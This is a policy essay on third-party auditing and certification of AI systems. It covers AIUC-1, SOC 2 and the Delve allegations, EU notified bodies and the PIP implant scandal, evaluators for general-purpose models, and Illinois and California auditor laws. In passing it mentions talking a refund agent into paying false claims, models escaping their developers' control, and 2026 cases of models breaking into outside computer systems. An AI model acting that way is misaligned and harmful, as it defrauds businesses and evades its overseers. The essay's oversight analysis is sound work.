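The combination makes technical sense. An accountant could confirm that the refund agent's maker controls who can change the agent's software, and technical testers could find out whether a customer can talk the agent into paying a false claim. A buyer would otherwise have to commission two assessments and work out how they fit together.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 |
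|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the criteria | ISO and IEC | AIUC | AICPA |
| What the assessor examines | How an organisation manages AI | An AI agent and the controls around it | A company's controls over security and, if it chooses, matters such as privacy |
| Who does the assessment | A certification body | An auditor that AIUC has authorised | A licensed accounting firm |
| Who checks the assessor | A national accreditor, if the certifier has one | AIUC | Other accountants, through peer review |
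| What the company receives | A certificate | A certificate | A report with the accountant's opinion |

The accountants' rules of conduct and peer reviews might provide some of the outside discipline that AIUC-1 lacks. But the reviewers would have to be able to judge the tests of agents as well as the accounting work, and AICPA now shares an interest in the product's success.

### Does an insurer have more to lose?

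A certifier that also insures the product has a financial reason to be careful. If AIUC wrongly certifies a refund agent that it also insures, it could face a claim as well as embarrassment. A credit rating agency, by contrast, collected its fee whether or not the bond defaulted. An insurer can also learn from every claim which fault its tests missed, and change the tests before certifying the next agent.

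Underwriters Laboratories is the usual precedent. In 1893 the electrical engineer William Henry Merrill inspected wiring at the Chicago World's Fair for insurers, who feared it would cause fires. The next year he founded the testing laboratory with insurers' backing. Its mark became familiar on American electrical goods, and manufacturers came to pay for the tests. Its record suggests that a certifier can keep a good reputation even when manufacturers pay it.

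AIUC's position differs from that of Underwriters Laboratories, which had insurers' backing but did not sell fire insurance itself. Fires were also common, and investigators could often trace one to a faulty wire, so companies that insured thousands of buildings soon learned which products caused losses. AI agents have a much shorter record, and a company may never discover that its agent leaked a customer's address.

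The argument also works only for customers who buy insurance. Suppose that AIUC earns $30,000 from each certificate and $10,000 from each policy, and that a weak agent has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 million claim, an average of $50,000 a year. AIUC then loses $10,000 a year on each weak agent it certifies and insures (30,000 + 10,000 − 50,000), but earns $30,000 on each one it only certifies. If a more lenient test brought in 20 weak agents and all of them bought insurance, AIUC would lose $200,000. If only five bought it, AIUC would gain $400,000 (15 × $30,000 − 5 × $10,000).

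These figures are invented, but they show that a buyer should ask what share of certified agents AIUC insures, how large the policies are, and who pays the claims. A company that only arranges insurance for a commission has much less to lose than one that pays the claims itself. AIUC could strengthen its case by publishing the answers, along with the number and causes of claims.

Even a fully exposed insurer cares about insured losses, which can be smaller than the harm an AI system causes. A policy might cover a refund agent that pays out too much but exclude one that wrongly refuses refunds to customers who write poor English. Most of those customers would lose $20 each and never sue, so the insurer would have little financial reason to test for that fault. Very large disasters create a similar gap, because the insurer's loss stops at the policy limit however many people are hurt.

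AIUC's roles create further conflicts. It owns the standard, so it can relax a requirement that too many customers fail. If Schellman became known as strict, AIUC could authorise more lenient auditors to keep sales growing. After a serious failure, AIUC might have to decide whether to admit that a certificate was wrong while it or its partners dispute a claim over the same agent. For an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, separate bodies handle most of these tasks, and each has some reason to notice another's mistakes.

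Combining roles is useful for a new technology because AIUC can turn a new kind of attack into a test within months, while an international committee may take years to revise a standard. AIUC could keep most of that speed and reduce the conflict of interest by letting an outside accreditor approve and suspend its auditors. Someone without a financial interest could also re-check a sample of the auditors' tests.

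### What happened to SOC 2

The accountants' side of the joint offering also has problems. Accountants have issued System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports since 2011. In a SOC 2 examination, a company that handles other people's data describes its controls, such as how quickly it removes the passwords of staff who leave, and an accountant examines them and gives an opinion. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitable on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

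Strictly speaking, a SOC 2 report is not a certification, as Amato explains in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, a podcast from AICPA's own journal. The report can include exceptions, such as five former employees whose passwords still worked a month after they left, and readers are supposed to judge whether those exceptions matter to them. In practice, many corporate buyers only ask whether a supplier has a report.

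A start-up that needs a SOC 2 report to win a contract has little reason to pay for a thorough examination if the customer won't read past the cover. Software companies have responded by offering to collect the evidence automatically and speed up the process. Some of this is useful, since a program can check every employee's password settings while a person might check 25. But in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, accountants said that promises of faster, cheaper reports were putting the credibility of SOC reporting at risk.

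An accountant can also depend on the software vendor for clients. Suppose that a small accounting firm gets 80 of its 100 SOC 2 clients from one vendor, which has promised them a report in three weeks. If the firm asks one of these clients for another month of records, it may lose the fees from all 80. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements ethics risks with tool providers* warns accountants about contracts that shift control, professional judgement or access to evidence to the vendor, or make the firm financially dependent on it. Credit rating agencies face similar pressure, but the vendor concentrates it by sending many clients to the same firm.

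In 2026 these worries focused on one company, Delve. Founded in 2023, it promised to use AI agents to get companies through compliance in days instead of weeks or months, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Its agents helped collect evidence and write reports, and in January one of its two founders told Inc. that it had more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries. A report then accused Delve of fraud. According to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, the report alleged that Delve achieved its speed "by skipping major framework requirements" and made clients complicit without their knowledge.

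The founders deny the allegations. In a video on 3 April they described the reports as "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". The Tech points out that some of Delve's clients handle Americans' health data, so if its compliance reports were fraudulent, those clients might wrongly believe that they were following federal privacy law. The allegations do not establish what Delve did. Speed alone would not prove fraud, because software can shorten the preparation and an accountant can finish a Type 1 report fairly quickly. But a Type 2 report requires observing controls over time, and nobody can observe three months of controls in a few days.

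AICPA has tried to tighten its checks. Accounting firms that do this work undergo peer review, in which other accountants examine a sample of their engagements. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a plan for AICPA staff to identify upcoming reviews of firms that perform SOC 2 work and contact the lead reviewers early, starting on 1 June 2026. A firm that does badly may have to revise its quality controls or let an outsider review completed engagements. In October, AICPA also proposed new criteria for the reports, with comments open until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

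New criteria will do little about an accountant who doesn't collect enough evidence. Closer peer review is more likely to help, but a reviewer who sees only the files might miss an invented record, as a paperwork check would have in Gujarat. Buyers could help by reading the exceptions and asking who introduced the accountant to the supplier. AIUC-1 may face the same pressure if large companies start to require it, because sellers of AI agents will then want the quickest auditor that AIUC has authorised.

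### The UK's plan to vouch for auditors

In September 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which considers how to tell good AI auditors from bad ones. The roadmap uses "assurance" to mean all the ways of measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, including audits. More than 524 companies offered such services in the UK, and the sector employed about 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The department admitted that the quality of these services was unclear, and cited research suggesting that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

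The department weighed three ways to improve quality:

| Option | What receives approval | Example | Department's main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | A person | An auditor passes an examination or joins a professional register | The training and the boundaries of the profession do not exist yet |
| Process certification | A method | A firm earns a quality mark for the way it conducts bias audits | It is slow and costly, and may suggest agreement on methods where there is none |
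| Accreditation | A firm | UKAS finds a certifier competent to audit AI management systems | There are too few standards to accredit firms against |

The department chose professionalisation as the most promising option in the near term. It would let auditors show customers that their staff had suitable skills, and give newcomers a clearer way into the work. BCS, the professional body for computing, had already called for a register of AI auditors. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025), a report with the Center for Democracy and Technology, had two months earlier set out options for building such a profession. The department thought it was too early to create a regulated professional body, so it planned to begin with a group of interested organisations that would help develop a skills framework and work out what information auditors need from the companies they examine.

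The department's doubts about process certification came partly from computer security, where approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, took six months to a year on average, and many firms dropped out because of the cost. An AI auditor who waited a year to have a method approved might find it no longer suited the newest models. Its concern about false agreement is also sound. If two good auditors would test Sift for age bias in different ways, a quality mark for one method could discourage use of the other before anyone knew which worked better.

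Qualifications address only part of the problem. Gujarat's auditors had relevant degrees and still filed false readings, and licensed accountants sign SOC 2 reports. A profession could help if it gave its members the confidence to refuse a client and struck off those who invented results. To do that, it would need someone to re-check their work, which the department did not include among its three options.

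The department left the certification of AI products out of its plan. Even a fully qualified auditor might have no recognised certificate to offer the supermarket on whether Sift ranks applicants fairly. BSI partly addresses this by selling a separate service that tests an AI system's algorithms, models and data.

Accreditation has advanced quickly since September 2025, although the department considered the market too immature to benefit fully from it. BSI announced its accreditation less than eleven weeks after the roadmap was published. ISOQAR was accredited by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation for AI management* (2026), and LRQA has also announced UKAS accreditation. All three were in UKAS's first group of seven certifiers, and 12 more organisations were already applying in a second group. This has made it easier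 to find a competent certifier of AI management systems, but it hasn't made it easier to find an expert who can test a model.

The roadmap also promised an £11 million fund for new ways to test AI, with applications due to open in spring 2026. The official website now marks the roadmap as a publication of Keir Starmer's government, which ended that year, so what remains of the plan depends on its successor.

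## The European Union's notified bodies

BSI's certificates for AI management systems are voluntary, but under the European Union's AI Act of 2024 some AI systems will need a certificate from a notified body before anyone may sell them. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that an EU member state has designated to carry out assessments required by EU law. Such bodies have assessed lifts, gas appliances and medical devices for decades. A passage of the Act's preamble, reprinted in DATUREX's *Recital 126*, requires them to be independent, competent, secure against cyberattacks and free of conflicts of interest.

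A notified body has legal authority from its first day, and the member state should have checked its competence and independence beforehand. But most makers of high-risk AI systems will never have to deal with one.

### Which makers may assess themselves

The AI Act's "high-risk" systems must meet requirements including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Article 43 sets out how the maker demonstrates this. An annex lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. In every area except biometrics, the maker assesses its own system without a notified body.

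Sift, the program that ranks job applicants, comes under employment. Before selling it to a supermarket in France, its maker would go through four steps:

1. It checks that its own quality management system, which covers matters such as design, testing and record-keeping, meets the Act's requirements.
2. It compares Sift's technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. It confirms that it designed Sift, and will monitor it after sale, in the way the documentation describes.
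4. It declares "on its sole responsibility" that Sift complies, in the words of the annex reproduced in INNOQ's *Conformity Assessment Procedure*, and adds the CE mark found on many products sold in the EU.

When a notified body has taken part, its identification number appears beside the CE mark. Sift's mark would have no number, but few supermarkets would know to look for one. Sift's declaration would be first-party, even though the law requires Sift to make it.

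Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd, have a stricter rule that depends on harmonised standards. European standards organisations write these at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission gives a standard legal effect by publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows the standard is then legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

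Suppose a company sells cameras that recognise banned fans at a football stadium. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the company may assess itself if it has applied a harmonised standard in full. It must use a notified body if no standard exists or if it has followed only part of one. When a standard is missing, the Commission can write "common specifications", which have the same effect as a standard.

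AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure in the law for that product, with the AI requirements added.

| System | If the maker follows harmonised standards in full | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Sift, or another system in the seven non-biometric areas | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
| Face recognition for a stadium | Self-assessment or a notified body, as the maker prefers | A notified body |
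| Face recognition for the police or immigration authorities | Self-assessment or a public supervisory authority, as the maker prefers | A public supervisory authority, acting as the notified body |
| AI in a product such as a medical device | The product law's procedure, including self-assessment where that law allows it | The product law's procedure, without any self-assessment option that depends on standards |

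For the stadium cameras, the company itself would decide whether it had followed the standard closely enough to avoid an outside check. A company that did need a notified body could choose any of them, so it could shop for a lenient one, as issuers have done with credit rating agencies.

National authorities provide some supervision of self-assessment. They can demand the documentation and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. A rejected applicant can complain to them. But an authority usually needs some reason to look at Sift, and an applicant who never learns why she missed the shortlist can't supply one.

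The Commission may extend notified-body checks to the other seven areas. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. A shortage of notified bodies could therefore become a legal reason for letting makers assess their own systems.

Amendments in 2026 took the choice of assessor away from some makers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable AI models, became responsible for outside assessments of certain systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission must give this work to a notified body, and can withdraw it immediately if the body performs badly. The maker still pays the notified body directly. This is closer to Gujarat's assigned auditors than to the usual arrangement, though the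 law requires neither a random draw nor re-checks. The change will affect few systems because few need an outside assessment.

### Later dates and missing assessors

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to products from 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its preamble gives two main reasons: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would designate and supervise assessors.

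Systems already on sale may escape the rules for much longer. If Sift's maker sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling Sift without meeting the new requirements unless it significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a deadline to comply, 2 August 2030. A maker therefore has a reason to release its product early and to describe later changes as minor.

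In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to write the standards, originally by April 2025. A draft on quality management reached public comment in October 2025. In a September 2026 press release, TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of the certifier TÜV AUSTRIA, still described the European work as under way (APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026)). TRUSTIFAI told companies that they need not wait, because it could already test and certify their systems. But its certificates are voluntary and cannot replace an assessment by a notified body.

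Designation of notified bodies had hardly begun. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, said of the new dates that designation could start only after further EU and national measures, perhaps in early 2027. On that timetable, no body would be designated under the AI Act at the end of 2026. Germany's upper house of parliament cleared the national implementing law in July. The TÜV association, which represents testing companies, then called for a designation process to be set up quickly, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026).

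The two delays could together stop the company with the stadium cameras from selling a new system. Without a standard, it needs a notified body to certify the system before it can legally sell it once the rules apply. If there is still no standard and no notified body in late 2027, the Commission will be under pressure to accept a weak standard, and member states to designate weak assessors.

Existing notified bodies may temporarily assess the AI in a medical device if their current designation already covered certain requirements for competence and independence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amending law does not make clear whether a body still waiting for an answer in February 2028 could continue. Its preamble describes the temporary power as lasting 18 months from July 2026, while Article 43 sets a deadline only for applying.

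Team-NB expects bottlenecks anyway. Even if designation starts in early 2027, less than two years will remain for member states to designate the bodies and for the bodies to assess the devices. Team-NB's members would benefit from quicker designation, but they have also been through it before. They had already warned that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the AI Act, as Taylor reported in *Euro Roundup* (2025).

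### Private standards and fundamental rights

The AI Act requires Sift's maker to look for biases that could lead to discrimination, but sets no maximum gap between the rates at which Sift shortlists men and women. If a standards committee set a maximum of five percentage points, an unelected body would be deciding how much unequal treatment the law allows. If the committee merely told the maker to choose a measure and record the reasons, the decision would pass to the maker, which is also unelected.

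The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this objection in 2021, when the Act was still a draft. They argued that much of the real rule-making would move to CEN and CENELEC, which had little experience of fundamental rights and were easier for industry to influence than for consumer or civil rights groups. Small charities also struggle to take part, as they do in the ISO committees. TRUSTIFAI says experts from its circle sit on the committees writing the standards, and advertises this as an advantage of its certificates.

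Defenders of the system reply that public authorities commission the standards and can reject them. The Commission defines the task, examines the resulting standard, and can refuse to publish its reference or publish it with restrictions. A member state or the European Parliament can object formally. The Act also lets the Commission write common specifications if a standard deals inadequately with fundamental rights.

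The EU's Court of Justice has strengthened this public control. It ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so it can interpret them. In 2024 it annulled the Commission's refusal to release four standards on toy safety, because people have an interest in knowing the law that applies to them. The presumption that comes from following a standard can also be rebutted, so a court could still find that Sift discriminates against women even if its maker had followed every clause.

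The reply is legally sound, but if the Commission received a poor standard in October 2027, rejecting it would leave makers with no standard a few weeks before the rules applied. The Commission would have more control if it settled questions such as the maximum gap when it requested the standard, before companies and assessors had planned around the answer.

### The implants TÜV Rheinland never tested

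Medical devices provide the longest and most public test of the notified-body model. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, chose the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body in 1997. TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV Rheinland also approved the design file, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel.

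PIP filled many of its implants with a much cheaper industrial gel instead. French government inspectors discovered this in March 2010. By then, about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A 2012 review for England's National Health Service found that the implants ruptured about twice as often as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud in 2013.

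TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, and employees later described hiding the evidence before the inspectors arrived. In those years it never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it and that it had done what the law required.

Purchase records could have exposed the fraud without laboratory work. A factory that makes 50,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, needs 15 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show that it bought only three tonnes of the approved kind, an inspector can tell that something else is going into the implants.

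Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that a look at PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the use of unapproved silicone. The German courts had to know what EU law demanded of a notified body, and in February 2017 the Court of Justice gave its answer in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*:

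- A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records.
- If it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.
- Its work existed to protect the people who would use the devices, but national law determined whether patients could claim compensation from it.

The second duty depends on evidence that a body is unlikely to find if it announces its visits and does not examine the product. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because the lower court had found nothing that should have made TÜV Rheinland suspicious. In another PIP case in 2020, the same court accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. A year later the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Women with the same implants could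 therefore have very different prospects of compensation depending on where they sued.

An AI company could deceive a notified body in much the same way, by showing it one model and running another for customers. The AI Act gives the assessor of a biometric system access to training and test data, and requires it to run its own tests if the maker's tests are unsatisfactory. But the assessor can examine the trained model only after exhausting other reasonable means of checking compliance. It must audit the maker periodically, though the Act does not expressly require unannounced audits. The equivalent of checking PIP's invoices would be comparing the model on the maker's servers with the version in the approved file.

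### A fake hip and a willing assessor

In 2012 reporters from the BMJ, a British medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph tested whether notified bodies would approve a dangerous product. They invented a manufacturer and an artificial hip with metal surfaces that rubbed together. Its design resembled hips that manufacturers had withdrawn for shedding metal into patients' bodies, and its file contained data that should have worried a competent reviewer. At least one notified body, EVPU in Slovakia, indicated it was willing to approve the hip.

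EVPU's approval would have allowed the hip into hospitals throughout the EU. A manufacturer needed approval from only one body, so a strict body in Germany could not protect German patients from a lenient one elsewhere.

The investigation did not measure how often notified bodies made such mistakes, because the reporters had looked for weak notified bodies. Regulators could measure this for AI by sending every notified body a product with a planted fault, such as a face-recognition system with a hidden tendency to mistake people with dark skin for one another.

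### Stricter rules and fewer assessors

The EU began tightening its supervision of notified bodies in 2013 and went considerably further with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which required every existing body to apply for designation again. Experts from the Commission and other member states now join the national authority in examining each body, so a lenient country can no longer approve an assessor on its own.

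Notified bodies must also make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer they audit at least once every five years, and test samples of its products. For certain high-risk implants, a panel of independent experts reviews the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence. A manufacturer may not apply to two bodies for the same assessment at once, and must tell a new body about earlier refusals and withdrawn applications. These last rules make it harder to shop around for a lenient body, but the manufacturer still chooses and pays its assessor.

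The new regulation severely reduced certification capacity. The EU had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices in 2012 but only 36 under the new regulation in January 2023. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. A certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. Hospitals risked losing devices they had used safely for years, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

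Some of those 80 bodies probably should not have been assessing devices, so the loss was partly a benefit. The mistake was to increase the work for each device while reducing the number of assessors. The same could happen under the AI Act, especially since many of the same bodies would have to assess AI while clearing their existing backlog.

There is now pressure to relax the rules for medical devices. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted on a reform of the medical device regulations. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, the German TÜV association, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members sell independent checks, so it was also defending their business. Even so, some of these checks were introduced in response to the PIP failure, and a reform meant to save time should protect the unannounced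 visits and product tests first.

### External evaluators for general-purpose models

The notified-body procedure covers high-risk systems but not the general-purpose models that many of them run on. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must evaluate these models and reduce those risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how. Most leading developers signed it that summer, but Meta refused.

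Under the code, a developer should have qualified, independent external evaluators test its model in addition to its own staff, with two exceptions. It doesn't need an external evaluation if it can show that the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already passed an assessment. It may also proceed without one if it searched early enough, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

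Under the code, developers should give suitable outside evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with fewer safeguards. This would let evaluators find out what a model can do when its usual refusals fail. But before release, the developer generally chooses which evaluators to hire, much as a factory in Gujarat chose its auditor.

The AI Office is trying to define who qualifies. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, attended by experts from 19 organisations, and published a report on 21 October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the relevant field, such as biology, have the skills to test models, and be free from the developer's managerial,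 financial or operational influence.

Participants generally welcomed the proposal but had questions and concerns, and suggested criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence. The AI Office had chosen the participating organisations partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some may eventually be scored under the system they helped to shape. The organisations also know better than most officials what a good evaluation requires. The report gives the AI Office's current views, which it can change.

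As with the Future of Life Institute's grades, much depends on how the AI Office combines the scores. If it averages them, a highly skilled evaluator that gets most of its income from the developer could score as well as one with moderate skill and moderate independence. Requiring a minimum score for each quality would prevent this.

The Commission can also investigate for itself. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand access to general-purpose models, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff a few days earlier, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). It will therefore depend heavily on external evaluators, and has to be careful about how strict it makes their qualification requirements. A developer can hire a friendly firm with little skill if the requirements are too loose, or, if hardly anyone can meet them, truthfully report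 that it searched for 20 working days, found nobody qualified and relied on its own tests.

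## State rules for AI auditors in Illinois and California

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's notified bodies for AI, and as of December 2026 no federal law required AI developers to hire an auditor. Illinois and California both passed laws on AI auditing that year. Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit from 2028, but it does not license the auditors. California will register AI auditors and designate some of them, but its two new laws do not require anyone to have an audit.

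### Which developers Illinois covers

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A company below the revenue threshold does not need an audit, however dangerous its model. Anthropic and OpenAI are large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

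From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The term covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. An incident counts only if the model contributes to it by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

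The framework must cover ten matters, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer still sets its own thresholds, which may help explain the bill's broad support. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reports that AI companies backed the bill and that it passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5.

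Even so, the Act makes developers' voluntary frameworks partly binding. Anthropic could still drop a promise to pause, as it did in February 2026, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company large enough to be covered, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

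### What the yearly audit must report

The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the part of the Act that contains the framework rules. The audit report must include:

1. whether the developer has substantially complied;
2. any material departures from the requirements, the reasons for them and recommended improvements;
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them enough power;
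4. the names of the people who worked on the audit;
5. the auditor's procedures for handling conflicts of interest, and any conflicts its staff have;
6. the methods it used and the kind of information it reviewed;
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

A favourable report would be close to a certificate, but the developer would have written many of the requirements, as under the White House accord. The auditor can check whether the company applied its own threshold for a dangerous model, but the Act does not let the auditor apply a stricter one.

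The Act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the auditor must check compliance with this clause. An auditor might need to test the model to judge whether a claim of low risk is misleading, though a less ambitious one could simply compare the company's public statements with its internal documents.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work. It may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes or copies. These restrictions help prevent leaks, but they would leave a second auditor with little to re-check.

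Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. This is more than the accord requires, but the developer makes the redactions itself. It can remove trade secrets and security details, though it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It may also redact the copy it shows state officials on request.

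### Independence under the Illinois law

A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It may pay the auditor, but whether and how much it pays cannot depend on the results. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in outside specialists.

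Even with the ban on payment by result, auditors have a financial incentive to avoid criticising a developer that could hire them again. The developer can choose a new auditor every year without giving a reason. Suppose an auditor receives a flat fee of $2 million a year, and a critical report would cut its chance of getting the next year's contract from 90 to 40 per cent. Issuing that report would cost it an expected $1 million in revenue (0.5 × $2 million). When the Federation of American Scientists proposed its clearinghouse in September, it complained that AI safety claims still relied entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies had selected, and the Illinois audits will not change that.

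The Act does not define a financial interest. The term clearly covers shares, but an auditor that also earns $20 million a year advising the developer on cybersecurity might argue that having the developer as a customer is not a financial interest. The audit section also does not bar an auditor from checking controls it helped to design, or its staff from taking jobs with the developer. The report must disclose conflicts, so readers may learn of some of these ties after the audit.

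Nobody in Illinois approves auditors or has power under the Act to stop a bad one from working. The penalties apply to developers, so if an auditor signed a false report, the Attorney General would probably need another law to act against the auditor. The Act has no re-checks like those that exposed false readings in Gujarat.

Officials might eventually identify poor audits from incident reports. Developers must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, so officials could notice if one happened soon after a clean audit report. But most incidents qualify only if somebody is killed or hurt, so there should be few to learn from, and the 2026 cases in which models broke into outside computer systems would probably not have qualified. The public will learn even less, because individual incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The state's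 yearly report, due from 2029, will contain only anonymised and combined information, so an auditor that missed the warning signs could keep its good reputation.

### "Generally accepted" by whom?

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American finance, that phrase refers to written rules backed by a profession. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes how both developed. Before the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, investors had no standard way to check a company's claims about its finances. Shared accounting principles, licences for accountants and an oversight board followed over nearly 70 years, as did the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals.

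AI auditors have nothing comparable, and the Act does not define the phrase. An accounting firm might apply the accountants' own standards, which require it to plan the work, collect enough evidence and keep records, but don't specify what evidence would show that a model cannot help someone make a pathogen. A technical evaluator might prefer the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard or the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed. Both are useful but too new to be called generally accepted.

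Suppose two firms bid for the same audit. One offers to review the developer's test records in 20 days for $300,000, and the other offers to repeat the most important tests over four months for $3 million. Each could sincerely claim to follow best practice, and the developer would choose between them. An Attorney General who thought the cheaper audit inadequate would have to persuade a court that accepted standards required more, while experts for each side disagreed about what those standards were.

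The law firm Cooley (2026) points out that AI audits, unlike traditional compliance exercises, involve complex judgements about a model's safety, the decision to release it and whether its safeguards work. An accountant who doubts a company's cash balance can ask the bank, but an AI auditor has no outside record of how likely a model is to help a terrorist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls the assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge. It adds that tests often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

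The vague wording can reasonably be defended. A detailed test written into law in 2026 might be useless by 2028, and changing it would take another vote. Because each report must describe its methods, other auditors can compare them, and an audit firm that did very little might be embarrassed into doing more. Developers could also run a trial audit before the requirement begins, as the law firm Skadden suggests in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

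The first few audits may set accepted practice. They will involve a handful of developers and the audit firms they choose, and neither group will have much reason to set a demanding precedent. To prevent this, the state or an independent body would have to publish at least a minimum standard before January 2028.

### California's registry of auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors, on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to set up the registry. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with California law.

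For example, if Sift's maker hired a firm to check its controls against a California rule on hiring software, the firm would have to register. If a supermarket hired the same firm to find out whether Sift ranks older people fairly, without reference to any state law, the firm probably wouldn't need to.

To register, an auditor provides its name and qualifications, a description of its services in up to 500 words, the laws under which it conducts audits, and a description of how it works, including the standards it applies. It must also explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The law does not require an entrance examination, though the agency can add professional standards later.

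Once registered, an auditor must follow more detailed rules on conflicts than in Illinois:

- It may not audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a tie.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a control that it designed for the company.
- Its staff may not seek, discuss or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit.
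- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with significant responsibility for the matter under audit.

Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law lifts the restriction when the audit ends, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply for a job with the company days later. This weakens the ban on job talks during the audit, because an auditor who hopes to work for the company has good reason to please it even if they wait until the audit ends to apply.

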